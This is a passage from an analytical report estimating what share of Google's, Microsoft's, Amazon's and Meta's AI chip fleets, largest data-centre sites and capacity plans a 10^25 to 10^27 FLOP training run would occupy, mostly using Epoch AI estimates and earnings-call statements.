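Meta had signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius (another specialist cloud company) that would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully under way. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta, about $1.34 per H100e-hour, that money would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned. Little of this capacity was available by the end of 2025, when the median estimate of Meta's rented chips was 91,000 H100e and the low estimate was zero. Google is also due to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX for $920 million a month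 starting in October 2026.

The dataset lists rented chips under their owner, so looking only at Meta's chips would miss a Meta model trained on chips rented from Google.

Ownership can be ambiguous. For example, outside investors will own part of Hyperion, a large data centre that Meta is building. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without applying strict legal or financial tests, so its fleet estimates can differ from a company's balance sheet without either being wrong. It warns readers not to use its figures to work out what assets the companies hold.

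### Chips sold and chips running

The estimates count chips that companies have bought, including some that aren't running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and the cloud company has to install and connect it. About 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six months.

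A short delay matters this much because sales are growing so quickly. If a fleet multiplies by g in a year and every chip takes q quarters to install, the fraction running is:

g^(−q/4)

Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold during 2025, so if new chips take one quarter to start running, 72% of the fleet is running. Meta's grew 2.8-fold, which gives 77%. Epoch AI's medians are close, at 69% and 74%, and allow for delays of half a quarter to two quarters. By those medians, Google was running 3.42 million H100e (range 2.62 to 4.55 million) and Meta 1.72 million (range 1.31 to 2.29 million).

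The length of the delay is the least well supported of these inputs. Epoch AI says detailed evidence is lacking and relies heavily on CoreWeave, which reported that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, and later "within weeks". The four hyperscalers may be faster or slower. In early 2025, many of Nvidia's GB200 systems stood unused for months after cloud companies received them because the racks overheated.

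Epoch AI argues that warehouses are unlikely to hold far more chips than these estimates allow, mainly because customers who couldn't install their chips would eventually stop buying. Continued sales growth is therefore evidence that installation has kept up. Storage is also expensive, since a chip that cost $30,000 to $40,000 earns nothing until it is running, and newer chips soon overtake it. But a temporary backlog is still possible, because a company worried about future supply may buy chips before it has anywhere to put them. A backlog that began in mid-2026 might not show in sales until 2027.

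Even a severe backlog of uninstalled chips would affect a run's share much less than the difference between a 10^25 run and a 10^26 run does. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two thirds of all chips wait in storage for a year and the rest go straight into service. The world total roughly tripled in 2025, so about 6.7 million of the 20 million H100e had been sold a year earlier. A third of the 20 million would be running, plus two thirds of the 6.7 million, or about 11 million. A run's share of the chips in operation would then be 1.8 times its share of the chips sold.

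The estimates count a chip as operational if it is available for work, even if it is idle. They don't measure how much companies use their chips.

### The share of a fleet that a run takes

Each share in the table is the number of chips a run needs in the starting case (16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation, 90 days) divided by the number the company owned at the end of 2025. For a 10^27 run at Meta, that is 433,000 ÷ 2,310,000, or 19%. The run lasts 90 days out of 365, so its share of the year's chip-hours is 90/365 of that, or 4.6%. The brackets show how far each share moves if the fleet is at either end of its 90% range and everything else stays the same.

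| Company and fleet | Kind of share | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 4.98 million H100e | At one time | 0.087% (0.074–0.10) | 0.87% (0.74–1.0) | 8.7% (7.4–10) |
| | Year's chip-hours | 0.021% (0.018–0.025) | 0.21% (0.18–0.25) | 2.1% (1.8–2.5) |
| Microsoft, about 3.5 million | At one time | 0.12% (0.10–0.15) | 1.2% (1.0–1.5) | 12% (10–15) |
| | Year's chip-hours | 0.031% (0.025–0.038) | 0.31% (0.25–0.38) | 3.1% (2.5–3.8) |
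| Amazon, about 2.5 million | At one time | 0.17% (0.14–0.21) | 1.7% (1.4–2.1) | 17% (14–21) |
| | Year's chip-hours | 0.043% (0.035–0.053) | 0.43% (0.35–0.53) | 4.3% (3.5–5.3) |
| Meta, 2.31 million | At one time | 0.19% (0.15–0.23) | 1.9% (1.5–2.3) | 19% (15–23) |
| | Year's chip-hours | 0.046% (0.038–0.057) | 0.46% (0.38–0.57) | 4.6% (3.8–5.7) |

A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes less than 0.25% of any of the four fleets while it lasts. At 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, a run takes about 1% of Google's chips or 2% of Meta's. Only a run of 10^27 FLOP is large enough that a company would have to plan its other work around it, and it still uses under 6% of the year's chip-hours.

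Uncertainty about the size of the fleet affects the share less than uncertainty about the run. The share changes by a factor of 1.5 from one end of Meta's range to the other, and by a factor of 3.3 if utilisation is 15% instead of 50%. The length of the run can matter even more. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 56% of Meta's chips if it lasted 30 days and 6% if it lasted 270.

The table also counts each H100e of Google's and Amazon's own chips as equal to an H100 at 16 bits, which is an approximation. Training in 8 bits would halve every share. If a fifth of the FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, a 10^27 run would take about 26% of Meta's chips instead of 19%.

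### Shares of a smaller pool

When the record is a list of purchases, a run should be compared with all the chips a company owns. Someone planning where to put a run can use only chips that are operating, and a company's AI laboratory usually has only some of those. The next table gives the share of each pool that a 10^27 run occupies at one time. The ranges again reflect only uncertainty about the pool.

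| Pool of chips | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All chips owned | 8.7% (7.4–10) | 19% (15–23) |
| Chips running | 13% (9.5–17) | 25% (19–33) |
| Chips available to the company's AI laboratory | 27% (17–43) | 44% (26–72) |

If Microsoft was running the same fraction of its chips as Meta, a 10^27 run would take about 17% of Microsoft's running fleet. For Amazon, the share is between 17% and 23%. It is unclear whether the Trainium counts cover chips delivered or chips already running, so the gap between delivered and running chips may be smaller for Amazon.

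The estimates for the laboratories are the least certain. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing power serves its cloud business. That half includes rentals to outside customers and much of the computing that answers business customers' queries to Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that the Google DeepMind laboratory uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to about 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e. Its range for that share is 32% to 67%.

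Meta's chips are divided between its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Later that year it began hiring top AI researchers at great expense. Industry analysts put the split at roughly half and half. Epoch AI uses 52% for the laboratory and calls its range for this share "pretty rough". With a small amount of rented capacity, that gives the laboratory about a million H100e, so the last row for Meta includes some chips that Meta doesn't own.

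Among tenants, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic 1.19 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These totals cover research, training and serving customers. A 10^27 run would take a quarter of OpenAI's chips and over a third of Anthropic's. Each company uses several cloud providers, so its chips aren't all in one hyperscaler's fleet.

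A run can therefore be a major commitment for the laboratory that carries it out while using only a small share of the company's chips. A 10^26 run at Meta takes about 4% of the laboratory's chips, but under 2% of all the chips Meta owns.

### A real case: Llama 3 in 2024

Llama 3.1 405B is the best historical check on these shares because Meta published both the size of the training cluster, about 16,000 H100s, and a forecast of its fleet. In January 2024, six months before releasing the model, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 H100-generation GPUs that year and to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by year-end. The cluster was 2.7% of that planned fleet.

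Meta's fleet was smaller during the run. A chart on the data-graphics site Voronoi, based on Epoch AI's figures at the time, shows Meta with 400,000 H100e by mid-2024. On that basis, the cluster was 4% of the fleet, and the run's 31 million chip-hours were about 0.9% of what such a fleet could provide in a year. The rule's slightly high count of 18,500 chips would make the share 4.6%. Using 600,000 instead of 400,000 as the fleet size changes the share more than that error does.

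Epoch AI now estimates that Meta had 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, almost exactly what Meta had forecast. The match gives some support to the method for estimating fleets, but the estimate isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI knew the forecast when it weighed the evidence on Meta's purchases. Meta never confirmed that it had reached the target. Adding AMD chips would bring the total to about 830,000 H100e, with a range of 660,000 to 1.05 million.

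A cluster's size can be a poor guide to the size of a training run, as Meta's next generation of models shows. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models. The cluster held 12 to 15% of Meta's AI chips at the time, depending on which of Epoch AI's fleet estimates one uses. But the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. That was about 4 or 5% of the fleet, close to Llama 3's share in mid-2024. Anyone who assumed that one run filled the cluster would have overestimated the run's share threefold.

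## Which part of a fleet can host a large run

Pre-training a large model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of fairly recent chips with very fast connections between them. A hyperscaler's fleet is split into many smaller groups at dozens of sites, with several generations of hardware, and most of them are busy with other work. A run's share of the whole fleet therefore understates its share of the chips that could host it.

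### Why the chips need to be close together

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip in a training run processes a slice of the data and shares its results with all the other chips, then they update the model together and start on the next slice. If one part of the system is slow, every other chip waits. To reduce this waiting, Microsoft's newest data centres put 72 chips with shared memory in each rack and have two storeys, which shortens the cables between racks.

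For the same reason, it is usually better not to mix old and new chips. If half the chips in a cluster were half as fast as the rest, the whole cluster would run at the slower pace unless engineers divided the work unevenly. Reinforcement learning has looser requirements, because separate groups of chips can generate answers to separate questions and exchange results less often. The shares below therefore apply best to pre-training.

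A run limited to one generation of chips occupies a noticeably larger share of those chips than of the whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Blackwells supplied roughly 63% of OpenAI's computing power. A 10^27 run would take 25% of all OpenAI's chips, but 39% of its Blackwells.

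How much of a fleet can host a large run depends largely on how its chips are spread across sites. Epoch AI lists eleven Google sites that had AI chips running at the end of 2025, each with between 18,000 and 210,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Together they had about 940,000 H100e, just over a quarter of what Google was running. The rest of its chips were at sites Epoch AI hadn't yet covered. Few of those sites are likely to be larger, because Epoch AI looked for the largest ones first.

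### The largest single site

Epoch AI estimates the size of individual data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It treats buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator. A fast network may or may not link them.

The largest site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.48 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. It belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), not to any of the four companies. The second largest was the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns about 1.02 million H100e that OpenAI uses.

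The table shows what share of each company's largest tracked site a 90-day run would occupy, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation.

| Company | Largest tracked site around the end of 2025 | 10^27 run | Largest tracked site in November 2026 | 10^26 run | 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New Albany, 210,000 H100e | 206% | Pryor (North), 637,000 H100e | 6.8% | 68% |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 117% | Fairwater Atlanta, 769,000 | 5.6% | 56% |
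| Amazon | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 92% | New Carlisle, 818,000 | 5.3% | 53% |
| Meta | Prometheus, 410,000 (January 2026) | 106% | Prometheus, 770,000 | 5.6% | 56% |

At the end of 2025, a 10^27 run would have taken 12% of Microsoft's fleet but wouldn't have fitted in its largest site. Google had the biggest fleet of the four and the smallest top site, so the run would have taken a share of that site 24 times as large as its share of the fleet. For Amazon, which had a larger share of its chips at one site, the ratio was about five.

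By November 2026 all four had a site that could probably hold such a run, though the run would fill more than half of the site. A 10^26 run would take 5% to 7% of the site, and a 10^25 run less than 1%.

Sites grow in jumps because groups of buildings open together. New Carlisle, in Indiana, went from 300,000 H100e in June 2025 to 471,000 that December, 686,000 in March 2026 and 818,000 in October, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI infers most of these dates from when roofs, generators and cooling equipment look complete. The October 2025 estimate has better support. That month, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 330,000 H100e, were running in Indiana. Epoch AI had estimated 300,000 H100e for the seven buildings then open.

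The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. A 10^26 run would have filled 54% of that site but would take 3% of Colossus 2.

### How reliable the site estimates are

Epoch AI expects its capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time for sites that have set the record, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. With an error of up to 1.3 at New Carlisle, a 10^27 run could occupy anywhere from 41% to 69% of the site's capacity.

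Some estimates have moved by more than that. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 760,000 H100e. At the start of October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated 536,000, and by late November the figure was 770,000. A 10^27 run would have occupied 57% of the site on the first estimate, 81% on the second and 56% on the third. Prometheus is hard to measure because it combines weatherproof tents, ordinary data-centre buildings and colocation facilities (data centres that rent out space).

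The 68% in the table for Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, is best read as a minimum, because the estimate of the site's chips looks too high. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* gives 637,000 H100e on 368 megawatts, or about 1,730 H100e per megawatt, and lists the chips as two types of fifth-generation TPU. But Epoch AI's own average for Google's TPUs of that generation and later is about 1,010 H100e per megawatt. At that rate the site would have about 370,000 H100e, which is too few for a 10^27 run in 90 days. If the chips are really the newer TPUv7s, Pryor can be compared with Lake Mariner, a site in New York State where Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies about 1,400 H100e per megawatt. Pryor would then have about 510,000 H100e, and the run would fill 84% of it.

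### Many runs at one site

A run confined to one site can still be hard to spot if the site has room for many others. At 818,000 H100e, New Carlisle could hold nearly 190 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP, or about 19 of 10^26, but only one of 10^27.

Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or about 70 in the time that GPT-4 itself took. This is a little generous, because it would require a utilisation of about 50% of the roughly 370,000 H100e that the site had at the time. At 30%, the site could do about 14 a month. It has since doubled in size, so it could now do roughly 30 to 50 a month, depending on utilisation. Lee expected a second Microsoft site, Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

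These counts are upper limits because they assume that every chip on the site is free for training and that the developer can use any group of them as a training cluster. Epoch AI warns that a company might not use a data centre as one cluster even if a network joins all its servers. Fairwater Atlanta probably serves both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to run finished models as well as train them. Maintenance and idle time also reduce usage, and AI data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

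Someone looking for a training run might not notice one of 10^26 FLOP at a site that can do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs a month, because the site may well be doing several experiments of about that size already. A 10^27 FLOP run would be easier to notice because it would displace more than half of the site's other work, but only if the whole run stayed at that site.

### One run across several sites

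Microsoft says it can spread a training run over sites in different states. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and connects by dedicated fibre-optic cable to its Wisconsin site, roughly 700 miles away. Microsoft describes the result as "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". Chips at different sites have to exchange results, so Microsoft built a separate network for this traffic, with 120,000 miles of fibre. It accepted the extra distance because no single location had enough land and power.

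The announcement explained what the sites were for but named no model that Microsoft or OpenAI had already trained this way. In it, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet because nobody had reached the necessary scale. Several months later, Epoch AI still described multi-campus clusters as uncommon, although developers had demonstrated them below frontier scale.

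Amazon has a similar arrangement for Anthropic, called Project Rainier. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in three states. That is about 660,000 H100e, more than twice what New Carlisle alone had at the time. A 10^27 run would have been too big for New Carlisle but would have taken 66% of the whole project. But "running" could easily mean answering users' questions, which doesn't require the sites to work together, so the report isn't good evidence that one training run spanned all three states.

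Training across nearby campuses may be easier than across distant ones. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter's survey of large campuses, describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, each with several campuses and a mix of AI and ordinary cloud work. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Google's Columbus site at about 220,000 H100e and nearby New Albany at 210,000. Neither could do a 10^27 run in 90 days alone, but together they would have been almost exactly big enough if Google could have cleared every other job off both.

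Joining sites only partly loosens the single-site limit. Fairwater Wisconsin had about 450,000 H100e by spring 2026, so the two Fairwater sites together have about 1.2 million. A 10^27 run would take 36% of the pair, compared with 56% of Atlanta alone. That is still three times the 12% it would have taken of Microsoft's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and the run would take an even smaller share of the larger fleet Microsoft has now. To reach the whole-fleet share, Microsoft would have to connect all its sites, including those with older chips, fast enough for training.

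One site has plenty of room for a run of 10^26 FLOP or less, so training across sites hardly matters at that scale. It matters more above 10^27 FLOP. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolated that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, far more than any site has today.

### What the developer can actually use

A laboratory can train only on chips it is allowed to use, so the next table compares a run with the chips each developer had at the end of 2025, across all sites. The figures are medians and 90% ranges from Epoch AI. The last column includes only chips for research and development (R&D), not those that serve customers.

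| Developer | H100e available, end of 2025 | 10^26 run | 10^27 run | 10^27 run as a share of R&D chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 2.5% | 25% (20–35) | about 48% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 2.7% | 27% (17–43) | 32–43% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 3.6% | 36% (25–51) | 36–73% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.4% | 44% (26–72) | unknown |

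The OpenAI total is the best supported. It is based on the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025, which leaves roughly 900,000 H100e for R&D. The total probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own cloud. Including them might raise the total by as much as a quarter, but OpenAI doesn't control them and probably couldn't move them to training.

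For Google, the evidence is much weaker. Epoch AI estimates, partly by elimination, that DeepMind has 46% of Google's running chips. Anthropic probably led the market for selling AI models to businesses and was using fewer than a million H100e to serve all its users, so Google was probably using fewer than a million to serve Gemini to business customers. That limits DeepMind's share of the cloud half of Google's AI computing to about 50%. Its share of the other half is largely guesswork, because search, advertising, maps and self-driving cars also need AI chips.

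Two estimates cover DeepMind's R&D alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's computing capacity went to DeepMind training, which would be 1.4 million H100e. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in shared expenses for 2025, mostly AI research, which Epoch AI roughly converts to something like a million chips. If DeepMind had 46% of Google's chips and training used 40% of Google's total, only 6% of the total would be left for running Gemini. That seems very low for products with so many users, so the 40% is probably too high or the 46% too low.

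At Meta, the laboratory competes for chips with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that the laboratory had roughly half of the chips, and its share has probably risen, because Meta has since promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". The recommendation models are large transformers, like language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. A 10^25 run on 4,300 H100s would use about as many, so the number of chips in a job might not be enough to distinguish a language model above the European threshold from an update to the advertising system.

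Tenants are a further complication because their chips are in several companies' data centres. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, about half of its total, at two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi. A 10^27 run would have taken 36% of everything Anthropic rented but 92% of the larger campus. OpenAI's biggest site is now Abilene, which belongs to Oracle. A 10^27 run there would take 43% of the site and none of Microsoft's fleet. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100e. Someone tracking only the four hyperscalers could therefore miss a tenant's largest run.

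Even the R&D pool is used for much more than final training runs. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments. Other laboratories show the same pattern. A 10^27 run on OpenAI's chips would occupy about half of the R&D pool for 90 days, or about 12% of the pool's annual capacity at its end-of-2025 size. A 10^26 run would occupy about 5% of the pool for the same period, so the laboratory could make room for it by delaying a few experiments.

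## Whether the run would show in capacity planning

Hyperscalers keep their capacity plans private, though executives describe the outlines to investors. A run would stand out in a plan only if it used more chips than the plan's usual margin of error. In the 90-day starting case, a run would use about 4,300 H100s at 10^25 FLOP, 43,000 at 10^26 and 430,000 at 10^27.

### What goes into a plan

In simplified form, the plan is one sum:

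chips free for new work = chips running + chips about to start − customers' reservations − the company's own use − a reserve for failures and urgent jobs

The number of chips about to start running depends on when buildings open. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had added 31 data centres between April and June. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that it added 24 more in the next three months. Large sites take years to build, but chips have much shorter lead times. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said on the July call that the company can "late bind" its more expensive components, meaning it commits to them close to when it needs them. A plan for the next two years is therefore fairly firm about the largest sites but much less firm about how many chips will fill them.

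Customers' reservations are firmer. Microsoft (2026) said on its January 2026 earnings call that it had already sold many of the GPUs it was buying to customers for most of the chips' useful life, and that its contracts with some of the largest customers covered all of it. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so planners can't expect to get those chips back soon. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of signed orders still to deliver, more than twice as much as a year earlier (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

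Hood also said on the January call that Microsoft allocates new GPUs first to its own Copilot assistants, then to research and development, and gives the remainder to Azure, its cloud business. Microsoft calls its fleet "fungible", meaning that the same chips can do many kinds of work, and it can change this division in the middle of a quarter. In late 2025 it moved some capacity to Azure and sold it within the quarter.

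Reserve capacity is the hardest part to measure from outside. Google's engineers say they may deliberately leave some machines underused so urgent jobs can start quickly. They also need somewhere to move work when hardware fails.

### Idle chips in a busy fleet

Google has published the most useful measurements of how fully a large fleet works. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, studied the TPUs that Google uses for its own work. They calculate efficiency by multiplying three fractions:

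- Scheduling goodput is the fraction of chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once.
- Runtime goodput is the fraction of that time in which a job makes progress and saves it. Work that a job loses in a crash doesn't count.
- Program goodput compares the job's speed with the fastest the chips could theoretically manage.

Capacity planning deals mainly with scheduling. Wongpanich and colleagues found scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size, which leaves less than 5% of chip time as slack. Google was running about 3.42 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so 5% would be about 170,000. A 10^25 FLOP training run would occupy 2.5% of that number, a 10^26 run 25%, and a 10^27 run 250%.

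This is a rough guide because the paper dates from early 2025 and leaves out the chips Google rents to customers. It also reports the figure by job size, so it is unclear whether chips with no job count as slack.

Even when there are enough idle chips in total for a big run, it can't simply take them, because they are in small groups at many sites. A training job can't start until it has all its chips in a suitable arrangement. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, may have to stop other jobs to clear a block. Google's scheduler avoids stopping the largest jobs, because they take so long to restart, and usually leaves the smallest ones alone too, so it mostly stops medium-sized jobs.

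In a full fleet, the total number of busy chips hardly changes when a large run begins, because the run takes over chips that other jobs were using. An observer would need totals for each use or job size to see a difference. Those totals have no steady baseline either, since the share of Google's internal fleet used for extra-large jobs grew markedly over a single year as large models became more common.

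Even someone who found a run's chips in the capacity plan often couldn't tell whether the run had crossed a legal threshold, because its FLOP total also depends on utilisation.

### Late sites and surprising demand

Forecasts of how many chips will be running can easily be off by more chips than a 10^26 run occupies. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 6,200 a day (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If they were all Amazon's Trainium2, at two thirds of an H100e each, a 10^25 run would occupy as many chips as Amazon installs in one day, a 10^26 run about ten days' worth and a 10^27 run about 105 days' worth. If they were all Nvidia Blackwells, the runs would occupy about seven hours', three days' and four weeks' worth. The real mix is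 probably in between.

If the whole installation schedule slips by ten days, the fleet is short ten days' worth of chips until the company catches up. At the Trainium2 rate, if that shortfall lasted a quarter, the company would lose as many chip-hours as a 10^26 run uses.

In October 2025, Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% within a year, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If Microsoft was running the same fraction of its chips as Meta, it had about 2.6 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Growth of 80% a year would then add about 4,200 H100e a day, so a 10^26 run would again occupy about as many chips as are added in ten days. The daily figure is probably low, because Microsoft may have been measuring electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt.

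Schedule slips of a week or more seem ordinary. Microsoft said in July 2026 that over the previous year it had cut the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them to work by nearly 50% in its largest regions. If that process had taken a month or more, the cut would shift a schedule by weeks. Suppliers can also be late. Microsoft's capital expenditure from July to September was $45.2 billion, though in July it had forecast more than $50 billion. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reported that the company attributed the shortfall to the late arrival of some capacity from other cloud companies.

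Demand is harder to forecast than supply. In mid-2025 Microsoft expected its capacity shortage to ease during the fiscal year that began that July. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm, reported that it had abandoned that forecast three months later. The shortage remained when the fiscal year ended. Anthropic's growth was an even larger surprise. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Extrapolating its tenfold growth in 2025 would have given about $16 billion.

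Better software can also free chips that planners had counted as busy. Microsoft said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads in the first seven months of 2026. With that improvement, a job that had needed 60,000 H100e would need 15,000, freeing 45,000, which is slightly more than a 10^26 run requires. Rising use will have absorbed some of the actual saving.

The combined effect of these errors shows up in Azure's growth. In July 2026 Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow about 45% in the next quarter, and it grew 48%. Revenue was $33.2 billion, so each point of growth was worth about $220 million and the three-point error about $670 million. At 2026 prices, that would rent 78,000 to 156,000 H100e for the whole quarter. This conversion only shows the rough size of the error, because Azure also sells plenty of computing that involves no AI chips.

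The next table compares these sources of slack and error with the three sizes of run.

| Source of slack or error | Rough size in H100e | 10^25 run | 10^26 run | 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack in Google's running fleet, at most 5% | 170,000 | 2.5% of it | 25% of it | 2.5 times it |
| One-week slip in Amazon's installations | 29,000–110,000 | 4–15% | 40–150% | 4–15 times |
| One-week slip in Microsoft's growth | 29,000 | 15% | 150% | 15 times |
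| Three-point error in the forecast of Azure's growth | 78,000–156,000 | 3–6% | 28–55% | 3–6 times |

A 10^25 FLOP training run is much smaller than any source of error in capacity planning. A 10^26 run is about the size of an error that planners regularly make, and a 10^27 run is much larger than every source of error.

### When demand exceeds supply

These comparisons aren't enough, because companies had no chips to spare in 2026. Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet the year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. In October he said that customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Microsoft described the same shortage in January and July. Hood said in July that whenever the company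 found extra capacity, it sold it within the quarter, and she cited prices in the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice, as a sign of tight supply.

In these conditions every run displaces another use of the chips, even a run of 10^25 FLOP. If a run takes chips that Azure would have sold, Azure loses roughly the run's rental value. At 2026 prices that is $18 million to $37 million for a 10^25 run, $180 million to $370 million for 10^26 and $1.8 billion to $3.7 billion for 10^27. In July to September 2026, those amounts would have been about 0.1, 1 and 10 percentage points of Azure's growth, though each figure could be off by a factor of nearly two.

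The shortage means each diverted chip-hour costs revenue, but it doesn't make forecasts more accurate. Losing one point of growth would be a significant loss of revenue, but that point is still smaller than the three-point error in Microsoft's forecast.

The company's own laboratory might make room for a run by delaying other experiments instead of displacing paying customers. The cloud business would then lose nothing, and the capacity plan's total for research would stay the same. This is the most likely outcome for a smaller run, since a final training run normally uses only a small part of a laboratory's research computing.

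### Microsoft's diverted GPUs

Microsoft's January 2026 call is the best public example of a company diverting chips from paying customers and explaining the effect. An analyst said that capital spending was growing faster than investors had expected, and Azure perhaps a little more slowly, and asked Hood what return the spending would bring. Hood described Microsoft's Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", because sales depended on how many chips Azure received after Microsoft had supplied Copilot and research. Azure grew 39%, and she said the figure would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025.

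Azure's revenue was about $22 billion in July to September 2025, based on the $33.2 billion and 48% growth that Microsoft reported a year later. Assuming steady growth between those two quarters, revenue was about $25 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and one point of year-over-year growth was worth about $180 million. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that would have rented 27,000 to 54,000 H100e for the quarter, about as many as a 10^26 run needs. But "over 40" is a minimum, so it would still have been true if Microsoft had diverted many times that number. On the growth estimate above, Microsoft had added about 650,000 H100e in those six months.

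Azure's growth rate gave outsiders no sign of the diversion. It came in slightly above Microsoft's forecast because the forecast already allowed for the GPUs that would go elsewhere. Investors learned of the effect only because an analyst asked and Hood chose to answer. She gave one combined figure for Copilot and research, so investors could not tell whether the research share included a large training run, many small experiments or neither.

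To detect a diversion, an outsider therefore has to look for a shortfall against the forecast, and a planned run wouldn't cause one. Frontier runs take a lot of planning, so most would already be in the forecast. An unplanned 10^27 run taken entirely from Azure in late 2025 would have been much easier to see, because it would have lowered growth from 39% to between 23% and 31%. Investors would have noticed, but a late data centre or the loss of a large customer could have had the same effect. Microsoft warns that Azure's growth varies from quarter to quarter with the timing of new capacity and the mix of contracts.

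### An owner's run and a tenant's run

The table gives a judgement for each size of run, assuming that demand exceeds supply and that the reader has the aggregate plan, which shows a total for each use.

| Run | Company training on its own chips | Tenant training on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Within ordinary planning error | No change in the hyperscaler's plan |
| 10^26 FLOP | Within ordinary planning error for the whole company | No change in the hyperscaler's plan, and a small item in the tenant's |
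| 10^27 FLOP | Noticeable to planners, and at Microsoft and Amazon probably impossible without lost sales | No change in the hyperscaler's plan if the tenant already has the chips, but noticeable in the tenant's |

The judgement for an owner's 10^25 FLOP run is the safest, because no plausible error in utilisation or fleet size would change it. At 15% utilisation, the run would need 8,700 H100s, about as many as Microsoft adds to its fleet in two days.

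Whether a 10^26 run would show is less clear. Over 90 days it would take 1% or 2% of any company's chips, but over 30 days it would need 130,000 chips, or 5% of what Microsoft was running at the end of 2025. A monthly plan might show the 30-day run as a rise in research use. In a quarterly plan it would average out to the same share as the 90-day run, because both use the same number of chip-hours. The run would also be easier to see in a plan for the laboratory alone, since the 90-day run would take about 4% of the chips at Meta's laboratory.

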